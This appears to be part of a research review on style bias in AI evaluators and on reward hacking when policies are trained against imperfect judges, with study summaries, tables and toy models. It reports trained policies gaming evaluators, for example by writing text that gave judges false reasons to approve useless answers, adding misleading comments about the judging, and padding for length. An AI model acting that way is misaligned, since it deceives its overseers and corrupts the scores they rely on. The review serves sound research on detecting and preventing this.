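The researchers repeated the training on models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that write out their reasoning, larger models had lower flip rates. Among reward models, the flip rate was low and barely changed with size. We would expect this if labels determine a reward model's sensitivity to style. The evidence would be stronger with ordinary labels, because this training had already removed most of the bias from even the smallest models.

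### Editing the evaluator

Developers can also correct a reward model after it is trained. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the model's last step, which converts its internal representation of an answer into a score. The method finds patterns in that representation that correspond to length, confidence, sycophancy and similar features, then reduces the influence of those that most affect the scores on a given set of answers. This reduction uses no data on which answers people prefer.

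Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The largest gain came on human comparisons chosen because style conflicted with people's preferences, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the 50% expected from guessing. The edits stopped style from misleading the reward models, but on average the models still couldn't tell which of these answers people preferred. Removing a misleading cue evidently doesn't make an evaluator better at judging content.

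The edits still helped in training. When Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original rewards, its score for unnecessary wordiness rose from 0.53 to 0.74. With the edited rewards, it rose only to 0.58, and the answers were rated slightly better overall. Another AI evaluator, Claude Sonnet 5, gave these ratings, so they may reflect its own preferences.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a reason to think that such edits can also work on prompted judges. They recorded a judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for the same answer with and without a cue. One cue was a note saying that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. The difference between the two recordings showed how the cue shifted the activations. Adding that shift to a clean answer's activations lowered its score much as the note did,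 and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the note brought the score back close to the original. Shifts of the same size in random directions had at most about a tenth of the effect.

The judge must therefore still have had most of the information it needed for the original score. However, Xu and colleagues present the experiment as a way to identify causes, not as a debiasing method. They steered only three kinds of discouraging cue, and at least some of those make claims about the answer instead of changing its style. A direction taken from one cue was only about 40 to 50% as effective when substituted for another's, so there is no single "style" direction to remove. Fein and colleagues similarly found that removing one direction worked well for length and hedging but poorly for sycophancy and for resemblance to particular models' writing.

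### When another cue takes over

Another problem with correcting cues one at a time is that suppressing one can lead the policy to exploit another that the evaluator also rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this "reward bias substitution" in a paper of that name.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a leading reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. With the heaviest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable indicator of whether its answers were right. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended factual questions but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty had none of these effects. The likely reason is that hedges use up tokens and reward models give them lower scores, so training with a length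 penalty discourages them in two ways.

The experiment clearly shows that the penalty had harmful side effects. It is less clear that overconfidence caused most of the harm, because confidence rose only four points while accuracy fell 15. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out or recall a fact.

Removing an evaluator's reward for length can make a model's answers more confident, even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose an evaluator adds 0.2 points for each unit of length and 0.2 for each unit of confidence. Suppose also that both cues are normally distributed with variance 1 in the starting model's answers, that neither is related to quality, and that β, the penalty for drifting from that model, is 1. Training then raises average confidence by 0.2 plus 0.2 times the correlation between the two cues. Without the reward for length, the increase is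 just 0.2, which is larger than before if the correlation is negative.

| Correlation between length and confidence | Rise in confidence before the correction | Rise after it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the first row, longer answers tend to be less confident, so the reward for length had been holding confidence down, and removing that reward doubles the rise in confidence. In the last row, removing it makes the policy less overconfident. The evaluator is identical in all three rows, so it would give the same scores on any fixed set of test answers, and the developer can't use those scores to work out which row applies.

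Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. To distinguish them, developers can train a policy with the corrected evaluator, or use the evaluator to select among many answers, and then measure quality and the other cues in the results. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind. Even a correction that passes is safe only for the cues developers measured.

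They also retested one published correction for length. Across answers to different questions, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same question. In those comparisons, after the correction, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers on one of the two test sets, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

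Substitution of one cue for another isn't inevitable. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained on edited rewards were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained on the original rewards. However, Claude Sonnet 5 did not rate the policies' confidence, which was the cue that rose in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

### What would make the bias fade

Evaluators should become less sensitive to style as they become more capable if they are trained to predict quality itself. Labels can come close to measuring quality when they depend on a proof checker, a program's tests or people with the time and knowledge to check an answer. In the simple model, halving the labellers' error halves the weight that evaluators eventually place on style. Greater capability should also reduce any bias that comes from learning the labels badly.

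The bias toward style should persist where evaluators can only be trained on human preferences, and it could grow. Human labellers don't become more capable when models do. If the answers they compare become harder to check, they will reasonably rely more on presentation, and the next evaluator will learn from their choices. Replacing them with a more capable AI labeller would help if it estimates quality, but one that has learned to predict human preferences will pass on the same bias.

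Correcting for known style cues can make an evaluator considerably better, but it doesn't give the general protection that optimists expect from better checking, because it misses any cue nobody has listed. A more direct test of the biased-target argument would be to add a style preference of known strength to a set of labels and train reward models of increasing size on them. If the argument is right, the models' weight on style will settle near the planted value. If that weight keeps falling towards zero, larger models are learning something closer to quality than what the labels reward.

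## What happens when a capable policy is trained to please the evaluator?

A policy that trains for long enough against an imperfect evaluator often learns to exploit it. The evaluator's scores keep rising while quality, as measured by an answer key or a stronger evaluator, stalls or falls. Even a weakness that barely affects verdicts on ordinary answers can cause this, because training rewards the policy for exploiting it. Better evaluators usually delay the problem or make it less severe, but it is unclear whether the benefit depends on the evaluator's own ability or on how much more capable it is than the policy. Most of the experiments used small models, and only some studied style.

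### Why a small weakness can matter in training

In the simple model of an evaluator that reads content with some noise, the weight on style fell to about 0.01 once its reading became very accurate. If we test such an evaluator on a fixed set of answers that differ in polish by a unit or two, style changes the scores by only 0.01 or 0.02 points. Most tests would miss this effect because it decides only near-ties.

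A policy in training can change how much of the cue its answers contain. Raising the cue by 100 units gains it one point, about as much as improving the true quality by one unit. Few cues can be raised that much, though an answer's length has no natural limit.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this only if it is strong enough. If the cue is normally distributed and unrelated to quality, raising its average by m units adds 0.01m points to the score and incurs a penalty of βm²/2, so the optimum is m = 0.01/β. The cue therefore rises by a negligible 0.01 units when β is 1, but by 10 units when β is 0.001. Several of the experiments below use no penalty, so only the length of the run and the policy's abilities limit the drift.

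The training algorithm can also magnify small differences in score. Many of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 7.00, 7.00, 7.01 and 7.01, the rescaled values are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 4, 4, 8 and 8. When the answers are equally good, a tiny preference for style therefore affects the policy as much as a large one would. Random noise in the scores will often hide the preference in a single group, but a consistent preference adds up over thousands of updates while the noise averages out.

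Not every bias is dangerous in this way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts an evaluator's scores by a constant, which can't produce a growing error. The sign of exploitation is that the gap between the evaluator's scores and a stronger evaluator's scores widens during training. A preference for a style cue can cause this because the policy controls the cue.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would prove correct, then used its predictions to reward a 4-billion-parameter policy. This evaluator looked excellent on fixed answers but was unsafe to train against. Given a correct and an incorrect solution, it scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time, or roughly 84% when both solutions addressed the same problem. But it also tended to give longer solutions lower scores, even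 among solutions to the same problem that were equally right or wrong, where the correlation between length and score was −0.43.

A policy trained on the raw scores exploited the effect of answer length on those scores by ceasing to reason. When the researchers subtracted an estimate of this effect, policies exploited whatever bias remained, and their answers grew or shrank depending on the strength of the correction. The policy trained on the corrected scores at first did better than one trained with the answer key, but then lost the gain.

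The researchers solved the problem by also converting the corrected score into a pass or a fail, so that a solution already above the pass mark gained nothing from a higher score. Policies trained this way did about as well as one trained with the answer key. All these runs used the same underlying evaluator, so the harm depended heavily on how the researchers turned its scores into rewards. But a policy can still use style to get a weak answer over the pass mark, and many open-ended questions have no natural pass mark.

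### Over-optimisation

Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising but true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only for the stage where true quality falls as the score rises.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

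The gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the evaluator picks one, they found

gold score = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning

gold score = d(a − b·log d).

The constant a measures how quickly quality improves at the start, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1 point, and the gain is gone by d = 4. Halving b moves the peak to d = 4 and raises the gain there to 2 points. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so policies could train against them for longer and improve more before quality declined.

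Gao and colleagues use answer length to explain why quality eventually falls. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Its scores are accurate for ordinary answers but become wrong once the policy writes answers longer than any in that data. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Singhal and others in which optimising for length accounted for a large part of the gains from standard preference training.

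Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described their results well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more strongly on simple features such as length, which is some evidence that greater capability helps.

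The work by Gao and colleagues has two relevant limits. Their gold standard was itself a reward model, so if it had given higher scores to long or polished answers regardless of quality, those scores would still have counted as true quality. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for policies that could.

### Planting style cues in the score

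The most direct evidence about style comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Nobody knows exactly which biases an evaluator has in ordinary training, so they created known ones by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the evaluator's score whenever an answer contained a particular cue. The four cues were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy separately with each cue on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and used a 27-billion-parameter model to score the answers.

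The policy learned to exploit the cue in six of the eight runs. The table shows when this began. An odds ratio above 1 means the cue was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps of training.

| Rewarded cue | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
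| Particular format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Exploitation never began in the other two runs, which gave a bonus for blessing phrases on the instruction task and for the format on the health task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced these cues by chance and so seldom received the bonus.

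The policy found cues earlier when they accompanied good answers, probably because training that reinforces a good answer also reinforces the cues that come with it. If this holds more generally, a policy will first exploit the style cues that an evaluator has most reason to trust. Clear formatting and a confident tone are plausible examples, since both often accompany good work.

The exploitation made the policy's answers worse. The policy scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training. Training without a planted cue raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But some of the affected policies hardly declined on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that an AI evaluator scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that this evaluator shares some of the planted preferences, in which case the benchmark could not have revealed the problem.

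Policies also differ in which cues they can produce. When asked directly for each cue, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the words, tone and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. Its use of the format also spread much more slowly in training. A more capable policy would presumably produce the format easily, so more capable policies may be able to exploit cues that weaker ones can't.

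However, we can learn little about faint preferences from these experiments, because the bonuses were large. The researchers counted an answer as good if it scored above 0.5 without the bonus, so the bonus alone was worth as much as the difference between a worthless answer and a passable one. They also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and the policy found the cues faster with a larger bonus, but in the same order. Even 0.3 is 30 times the weight of 0.01 in the simple model.

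### Training against reasoning evaluators

Reasoning helps evaluators find errors, so it might also make them harder to fool when a policy is trained to please them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same kind of design as Gao and colleagues. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller evaluators from the Qwen3 family. Some of these evaluators gave a score immediately. Others, also trained on the gold standard's written reasoning, reasoned before scoring.

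The researchers then trained three policies, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, against each evaluator for up to 1,200 steps. They tested the trained policies on 1,000 new requests, using both the evaluator from training and the gold standard.

Most policies trained against the evaluators without reasoning eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own evaluator, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. Increasing the evaluator's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally delayed the decline and raised the peak gold score, but every policy had failed badly by the end. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the decline.

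With reasoning evaluators, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read the answers and found that the policies had learned to mislead the gold standard. Instead of doing what the user asked, the 8-billion-parameter policy wrote text that gave the evaluator false reasons to approve of a useless answer. It did this consistently in more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to warn against the strategy, but it still worked.

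The strategy also worked on an evaluator not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and a little below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. The policies trained from the other two models did not reach the same level, so the result shows that training can find such a strategy, but not that it always will.

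Another 8-billion-parameter policy, trained with an evaluator that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by misleading the evaluator. These scores include the benchmark's statistical correction for style. Without it, the policy won more than 95% of the time, so style may have contributed a little, but most of the effect came from manipulative content.

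For five of the evaluators, the table shows how closely they agreed with the gold standard on fixed answers and what happened in training. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Evaluator used in training | Agreement with gold standard | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
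| 8B, reasoning, but never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

An evaluator's agreement with the gold standard on fixed answers did not predict how well the policies trained against it would do. The evaluator with rubrics had the highest agreement, but its policies failed. Policies trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning evaluator earned high gold scores, even though that evaluator had the lowest agreement.

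Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, because it had this effect only when the evaluator had learned from the gold standard's reasoning. These evaluators may have picked up the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a strategy that exploited those weaknesses worked on both. If so, the reasoning evaluators' failures were harder to see because the gold standard, which should have exposed them, had the same weaknesses, and these evaluators were no safer to train against.

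A policy with 8 billion parameters misled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, two far more capable models, even though neither had scored its answers during training. Any check that relies on a stronger AI evaluator could therefore be misled in the same way, and the gold scores in studies of this kind are trustworthy only if someone reads the answers.

### The evaluator's ability or its lead over the policy?

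There are two accounts of what determines how badly a policy exploits an evaluator. One is that it depends on the capability gap, meaning how far the evaluator is ahead of or behind the policy. The other is that it depends on the evaluator's own ability. The difference matters because evaluators and policies will probably improve together. When both improve at the same rate, the evaluator becomes safer to train against if its own ability matters, but not if only the gap matters.

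*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) offers the most explicit model of the gap. In its experiments, language models played four games in which an overseer tried to stop an opponent from getting away with something. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a program and another model inspects the code. In another, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. Every model received an Elo rating for general ability and another for each role. The difference between the two sides' role ratings in a game gives the overseer's chance of winning.

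Over the relevant range, skill in a role rises roughly in a straight line with general ability. Let g be the general ability of each side, m the rate at which it turns ability into skill, and c a constant. If E stands for the evaluator and P for the policy, then

policy's advantage = (c_P − c_E) + m_P(g_P − g_E) + (m_P − m_E)g_E.

The middle term depends on the capability gap, and the last term depends on the evaluator's ability. The last term disappears only if both sides gain equally from being more capable. Suppose a policy and an evaluator are evenly matched, and both gain 400 points of general ability. If the evaluator's rate is 1 and the policy's is 0.5, the evaluator's chance of winning rises from 50% to 76%. If the rates are reversed, it falls to 24%.

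In three of the four games, including the main version of the debate, the overseer gained more from general ability than its opponent did. The exception was the game with hidden flaws in code, and even there the more capable models were better at producing flaws that worked, not at hiding them. Engels and colleagues modeled the gap between overseer and opponent, but their results suggest that the evaluator's ability matters too. However, the models in these games were only prompted, and training a policy against an overseer could lead it to weaknesses that prompting doesn't reveal.

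Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the most capable policy in any of these studies, a model in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task was competition mathematics, and the evaluator, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had no answer key. At first, the policy solved slightly fewer problems than the evaluator could, but it soon solved more.

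The policy's accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write in an authoritative tone and to add misleading comments about the judging. The evaluator's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers weakened the evaluator by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, the policy exploited it sooner.

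Kenton and colleagues say that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their experiment fits that claim but can't establish it, because weakening the evaluator lowered both its ability and its ability relative to the policy. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare pairs of models in which the more capable evaluator is further behind its policy.

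In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) looked for such pairs. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on elementary maths problems against evaluators with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations. Each evaluator saw a problem and a solution and judged, without reasoning first, whether the final answer was correct.

The table shows two comparisons Wang chose in advance. An evaluator's AUC is the chance that it scores a correct solution above a wrong one. Its lead is the difference, in log-odds, between its AUC and the share of problems the policy could solve. The fooled share ranges from 0 (the evaluator accepts no more wrong answers than before training) to 1 (it accepts every wrong answer).

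| Comparison | Policy / evaluator | Evaluator's lead | Evaluator's AUC | Steps until half fooled | Final fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B / 3B | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B / 7B | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B / 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B / 3B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the evaluator with the larger lead failed sooner and accepted more wrong answers in the end, so the gap was not decisive. The evaluator with the higher AUC did better each time.

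Across all 12 combinations, the final fooled share had a correlation of −0.69 with the evaluator's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the evaluator's lead (95% interval −0.80 to 0.34). This favours the evaluator's own ability as the explanation, but Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. They are hard to separate because, with only two policies, an evaluator's lead is its own ability minus one of two constants, so the two measures rise and fall together.

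An evaluator's size did not reliably predict how well it resisted being fooled. Three evaluators with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, ended with fooled shares of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 9% and 2% under the two evaluators that were fooled most, but was still 33% under the third.

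The evaluator was smaller than the policy in only one of the 12 combinations, and the two solved problems about equally well. Wang found no sign there that the gap mattered, but the other evaluator in that comparison already accepted nearly every wrong answer, so there was little room for a worse result. The study barely tests policies that are clearly more capable than their evaluators, which are the main concern of the gap account.

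A cleaner way to vary the gap is to keep the evaluator fixed and change the policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. At regular intervals, the researchers took the rubric criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to mark as satisfied and measured the share that three much stronger models unanimously rejected.

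That share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies. The largest policy was more than four times the size of the smallest but did not exploit the evaluator more. Gao and colleagues found much the same in 2022. Their policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters over-optimised about equally and reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points.

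Changing the evaluator made a large difference. When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o-mini, the 7-billion-parameter policy's share of false credits on medical questions stayed between 15 and 21%, with no upward trend. Wang also cites work by Raychev and others on creative writing, which used models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. There, the evaluator's size mattered most, even when the evaluator was already far larger than the policy.

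These results suggest that the evaluator's own ability matters more than the gap between evaluator and policy. But they cover a narrow range of model sizes, and policies may need to pass some threshold of capability before they can exploit an evaluator in new ways. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy needed hundreds of training steps to find its strategy. A much more capable policy might find a similar one early on, or one that no policy of this size could find. Comparing models with 7 and 32 billion parameters can't rule that out.

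### When the criteria themselves reward length

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a more accurate evaluator wouldn't fix. They trained a policy on medical questions with the stronger evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, and had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics from training, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

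On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points but lowered their conciseness by 2.91, their factual correctness by 0.85 and their overall quality by 1.02. The answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Less than 9% was on checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be bloated or misleading. A policy that adds more of everything will therefore satisfy more criteria.

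The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, since the researchers did not rewrite the rubrics and train again. The judges without rubrics may also have had their own style preferences, although they marked down long answers, the opposite of the usual bias. If the explanation is right, an evaluator could apply its instructions perfectly and still push policies towards long, dense answers. To avoid this, it would need the ability to see that an answer had become worse and permission to go beyond the written criteria.

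### Which weakness a policy exploits first

An evaluator may have many weaknesses, and a policy will not exploit all of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one a policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce a flawed kind of answer only if the policy produces it and the evaluator accepts it. They therefore multiplied the rate at which the policy produces such answers by the rate at which the evaluator accepts them. Exposure is their term for this product, counted over the 256 answers in each training step.

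Suppose a policy writes one kind of empty answer 2% of the time, and the evaluator accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. Another kind may fool the evaluator 90% of the time, but if the policy writes it only 0.3% of the time, the exposure is just 0.7. Based on exposure, we would expect the policy to exploit the first kind sooner, even though it is less convincing, because it comes up more often.

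The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven evaluators and 14 kinds of flawed answer to maths problems. The policy almost never produced such answers on its own, so for all but three of the main runs, the researchers planted them in its earlier training data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was the flaw the evaluator accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the flaw the policy produced most often in only two.

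In six further runs, the researchers planted only two flaws each time and recorded their predictions before training. They chose pairs in which exposure predicted one flaw, while either the evaluator's acceptance rate or the policy's production rate predicted the other. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

The evaluator's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of which flaws a policy would exploit. It scored 0.379, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while exposure scored 0.974. The comparison is a little unfair, since a single accuracy figure can't distinguish between two flaws in the same evaluator. But accuracy was also a poor predictor of which evaluators were vulnerable. Of two closely related evaluators, the more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the less accurate in only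 one run.

Blocking a known flaw gave little protection. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the first flaw ruled out, the policy exploited another one only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Similarly, a penalty on length made a policy more confident.

The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems, which it could rarely solve. When few answers in a group earn a reward, GRPO makes a larger adjustment for each one that does. A false success on a hard problem therefore counted about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem. This suggests that a more capable policy might cheat less on a given task, since it could more often earn the reward by solving it.

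That reassurance doesn't apply to style, because a policy can add a style cue to a correct answer and be rewarded for both, whereas a flawed maths answer replaces a correct one. Style cues are also common from the start. About half of a policy's answers are longer than its median answer, so training can reward length immediately. Even a slight preference for length should therefore take effect early, while a rare manipulative answer would become common only if the evaluator accepted it often.

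Rare flaws may still matter in long training runs. The runs by Lyu and colleagues lasted 300 steps, while the misleading strategy in the study by Liu and colleagues took off only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Longer training gives a policy more chances to find a rare flaw, which an audit of a few thousand sample answers could easily miss.

### How much of the evidence is about style?

The studies cover several kinds of weakness, and most of them used models far smaller than today's leading ones. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

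| Study | Policy | Evaluator in training | What the policy exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | Up to 3B | Not separated |
| Li and colleagues | 4B | Similar size | Style: length |
| Wang and colleagues | 4B | 27B plus planted bonuses | Mostly style |
| Liu and colleagues | 4B to 8B | 1.7B to 14B | Mainly manipulative content |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B to 32B | GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-120b | Unmet criteria, and rubrics that favour length |
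| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Wrong and manipulative content, with some style |
| Haosen Wang | 0.5B and 1.5B | 0.6B to 8B | Fluent but wrong maths |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1.5B | 0.5B to 35B | Empty or false answers |

The best evidence about style in a larger model comes from a critic that Kenton and colleagues added to their study to protect the evaluator. The critic argued against each solution before the evaluator gave its verdict. It was the same model as the policy and was trained at the same time. Without a length limit, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the evaluator's preference for long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though at the highest limit the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and still sometimes dominated.

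With the limits in place, the critic helped. The policy's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy trained with the answer key. More importantly, its accuracy no longer declined as training went on. The critic gave the evaluator better information about the content, but only after the researchers restricted the critic's style by hand. They note that a tight length limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

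The results on wrong and manipulative content may not apply to style. The studies suggest that better evaluators detect more false sums and misleading claims, but two correct answers that differ only in style contain no error to detect. Evaluators could therefore become much harder to deceive and still push policies steadily towards a particular style. This would usually do less harm than rewarding wrong or manipulative content, at least until the style made the substance worse, as it did when medical answers became longer and less accurate.

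No study in this group trained policies of increasing capability against equally capable evaluators and measured the effect of a slight preference for style. Researchers could do this by planting a bonus of, say, 0.01 to 0.05 for a harmless cue and increasing the size of the policy and the evaluator, both together and separately. If exploitation stayed the same whenever the capability gap between the two stayed the same, that would support the gap account. If exploitation shrank as the evaluators improved, even against equally capable policies, that would support the optimists, who currently lack such evidence.

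## How far can today's trends be projected?

Today's trends cannot be projected far enough to settle the dispute. Researchers can show that a bias shrinks as evaluators get larger, but at the sizes they have tested, a bias that will vanish can look almost identical to one that will level off. In related safety problems, some trends have stalled or reversed, and Go programs far stronger than any human still lose to opponents that amateurs can beat. Bias will also get harder to measure, because once evaluators judge better than human experts, disagreeing with the experts no longer shows that an evaluator is wrong.

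### How a good fit can give a bad forecast

Take an invented example. Let the bias be the flip rate minus the noise floor, and let N be the evaluator's size in billions of parameters. Suppose the true relationship is

bias = 0.4 × N^(−0.5) + 0.05

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the constant stays the same. Researchers who don't know this formula test evaluators at sizes 1, 4 and 16 and find biases of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15. Because the bias fell to a third between sizes 1 and 16, they fit a power law, 0.45 × N^(−0.396), in which it falls to a third again with every further 16-fold increase in size.

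| Size (N) | True bias | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.056 | 0.017 |

The power law misses the middle measurement by one percentage point, an error most experiments would not detect. But at size 4,096, its forecast is less than a third of the true value.

Collecting more data at the same three sizes would be an inefficient fix. Even if researchers knew the other two values exactly, they would need about 7,500 verdicts at size 4 to tell 0.25 from 0.26, whereas about 430 verdicts at size 256 would distinguish 0.075 from 0.05. Predicting the largest model's result from the other two, a common check, wouldn't expose the error either, because a power law through the first two points gives 0.14 at size 16, close to the true 0.15.

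Optimists expect the constant to be zero, while the biased-target argument implies that it isn't, and data from small models fit both views. The example isn't evidence that a floor exists, since one could just as easily invent a curve in which the bias collapses at an untested model size.

Improvement that follows a pure power law can also be too slow to be reassuring. On Takemoto's moral dilemmas, where the exponent was −0.10, halving the distance between models and people would take roughly a thousandfold increase in model size.

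### A separate exponent for each risk

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring such trends one risk at a time. The quantity of interest is the burden, the effort that a given training method needs to bring a risk below a fixed level. For a model of size N, the hypothesis is

burden = a × N^α

with different constants a and α for each risk. If the budget for safety grows in proportion to size, an exponent α below 1 means that the burden takes a shrinking share of it. With an exponent of 0.6, for instance, a model ten times larger needs about four times the effort, so the share falls to 40% of what it was. With an exponent above 1, the share keeps growing.

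Canale also proves a result that covers the invented example. When a total is the sum of several power laws with different exponents, its slope on a logarithmic plot keeps rising towards the largest exponent. A straight line fitted to small models therefore underestimates the total for large ones. In the example, the exponents are −0.5 and 0, and the slope rises from −0.44 at size 1 to −0.33 at size 16 and −0.06 at size 4,096. The proof assumes that every component follows a power law at all sizes. If one saturates or disappears in large models, the forecast can be too high instead.

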